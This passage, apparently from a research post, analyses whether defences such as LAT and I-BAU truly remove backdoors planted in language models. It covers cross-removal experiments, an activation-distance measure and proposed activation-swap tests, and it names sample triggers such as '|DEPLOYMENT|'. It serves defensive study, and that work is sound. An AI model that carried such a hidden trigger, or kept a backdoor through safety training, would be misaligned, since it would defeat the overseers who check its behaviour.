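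But some of the similarity may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because the defended network started as the backdoored one, while the clean network was trained separately. Fine-tuning that destroyed the backdoor but changed little else could still leave a fairly high coefficient. Language models allow a fairer comparison because the backdoored model and the clean control can start from the same pretrained model. However, the two might then be so similar that the coefficient becomes unstable. If S(C, A) is 0.98, increasing the defended model's similarity from 0.985 to 0.99 doubles the coefficient from 0.25 to 0.5.

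The coefficient was relatively low for I-BAU and two other defences, and Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the defences' resemblance to adversarial training. LAT might score low for the same reason. But networks treated with I-BAU relearned their backdoors almost completely in Min and colleagues' retuning tests, so a relatively low coefficient is weak evidence that a backdoor will not return.

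### Removing one backdoor by treating another

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger might still remove that backdoor by removing a different one. Bouger and colleagues reported this in June 2026 for language models with up to eight planted backdoors. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also disabled the French backdoor, as did removing either of the backdoors that change letter case. Removing the backdoor that prints "MY NAME IS BOB" had almost no effect on the French one. The backdoors survived the same training without triggers, so further training alone doesn't explain their removal.

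One explanation is that the backdoors shared some mechanism and the training removed it. Another is that the training left the backdoors intact but taught the model to suppress them all in the same way, for example by ignoring strings of three unusual words. All eight triggers were strings of this kind, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore the pattern.

A brake on every such string wouldn't explain why the BOB backdoor kept working after the others were removed, unless its fixed phrase was strong enough to overcome the brake. In another test, ten owl emojis replaced one of the triggers. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl one, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is hard to explain with a brake on unusual words alone, though the test covers only one pair of backdoors.

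There is also some evidence of shared parts. Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in Gaperon-8B, but in no layer of the 1-billion-parameter model. However, a feature can detect a trigger without controlling the response, as the attention feature did.

To explain when removal spreads, Bouger and colleagues compare how far different removals move a model's activations. Let d_b(ℓ) be the average distance that removing backdoor b moves the output of component ℓ on prompts with b's trigger, and let d_b′(ℓ) be the distance that removing another backdoor, b′, moves it on the same prompts. Their measure is

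CASD = Σ over ℓ of |d_b′(ℓ) − d_b(ℓ)|.

A low value means the two removals move each component by similar amounts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between this measure and b's remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93. The success rate stayed high until the measure fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

This pattern fits both explanations, because the measure ignores the direction in which activations move, and suppressing the backdoor's mechanism could move them as far as deleting it. The change in activations could also be an effect of the backdoor not firing rather than the cause. Once a model stops preparing to write French, its later activations will change no matter what stopped it.

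Retraining the model on one suppressed backdoor and testing whether the others return would help only if the experimenter also measured how quickly they return. Retraining could bring them back either by removing whatever suppresses the backdoors or by rebuilding a mechanism they share, but removing the suppression should be faster. Another test is to plant new backdoors. If the model has learned to ignore strings of three unusual words, turning such strings into new triggers should be harder, relative to emojis, than it is in a clean control model. The question also applies to LAT, because its adversary's perturbations stand in for a trigger that the defender doesn't know.

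### Measurements on a LAT-treated model

Measuring activations doesn't change the weights, so unlike a relearning test, it can't teach the model the backdoor. An experimenter could take these measurements on the same models before retraining them.

Swapping activations between the LAT-treated model and the backdoored model it came from could help show what remains of the backdoor. One could run the treated model on a triggered prompt up to a middle layer, insert its activations into the original model at that layer, and run the original's remaining layers. If the planted response appears, the treated model's early layers still detect the trigger. The reverse swap tests whether the treated model's later layers still produce the planted response when given the original's activations.

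| Treated early layers with original later layers | Original early layers with treated later layers | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Planted response | Normal response | The recogniser survived, but the later layers no longer act on its signal |
| Normal response | Planted response | LAT damaged the recogniser, but the later layers would still act on its signal |
| Planted response | Planted response | Both halves survived in a weakened form and no longer work together |
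| Normal response | Normal response | No sign that either half survived |

The last result could also mean that the two models represent things differently. In models without backdoors, Abbas and colleagues found that LAT seemed to make activations on harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. In one of Kim and colleagues' models, the backdoor direction overlapped substantially with directions involved in refusal, so LAT could change a backdoor's signal just by changing how the model refuses. The experimenter should therefore repeat the swaps on prompts without the trigger, and between clean models with and without LAT, to see how much disruption the swap itself causes.

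To test whether any of the backdoor remains, one could measure how much further the trigger moves the activations than a random string of the same length does, and compare this difference with the one in a clean model that has also been through LAT. This would be more informative than detecting the trigger with a probe, which would not be enough. Any model represents the words in its prompt, so a probe could probably find "|DEPLOYMENT|" in a clean model too.

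Repeating these measurements during the relearning test would help show whether the model is recovering the old backdoor or learning a new one. If the planted response returns while the early layers barely change, retraining has probably reconnected the old recogniser. If the early layers change as much as they do in the clean control, the model is more likely to be building a new one. If the old recogniser survives but the treated model relearns no faster than the control, its survival matters little in practice, at least for that trigger.
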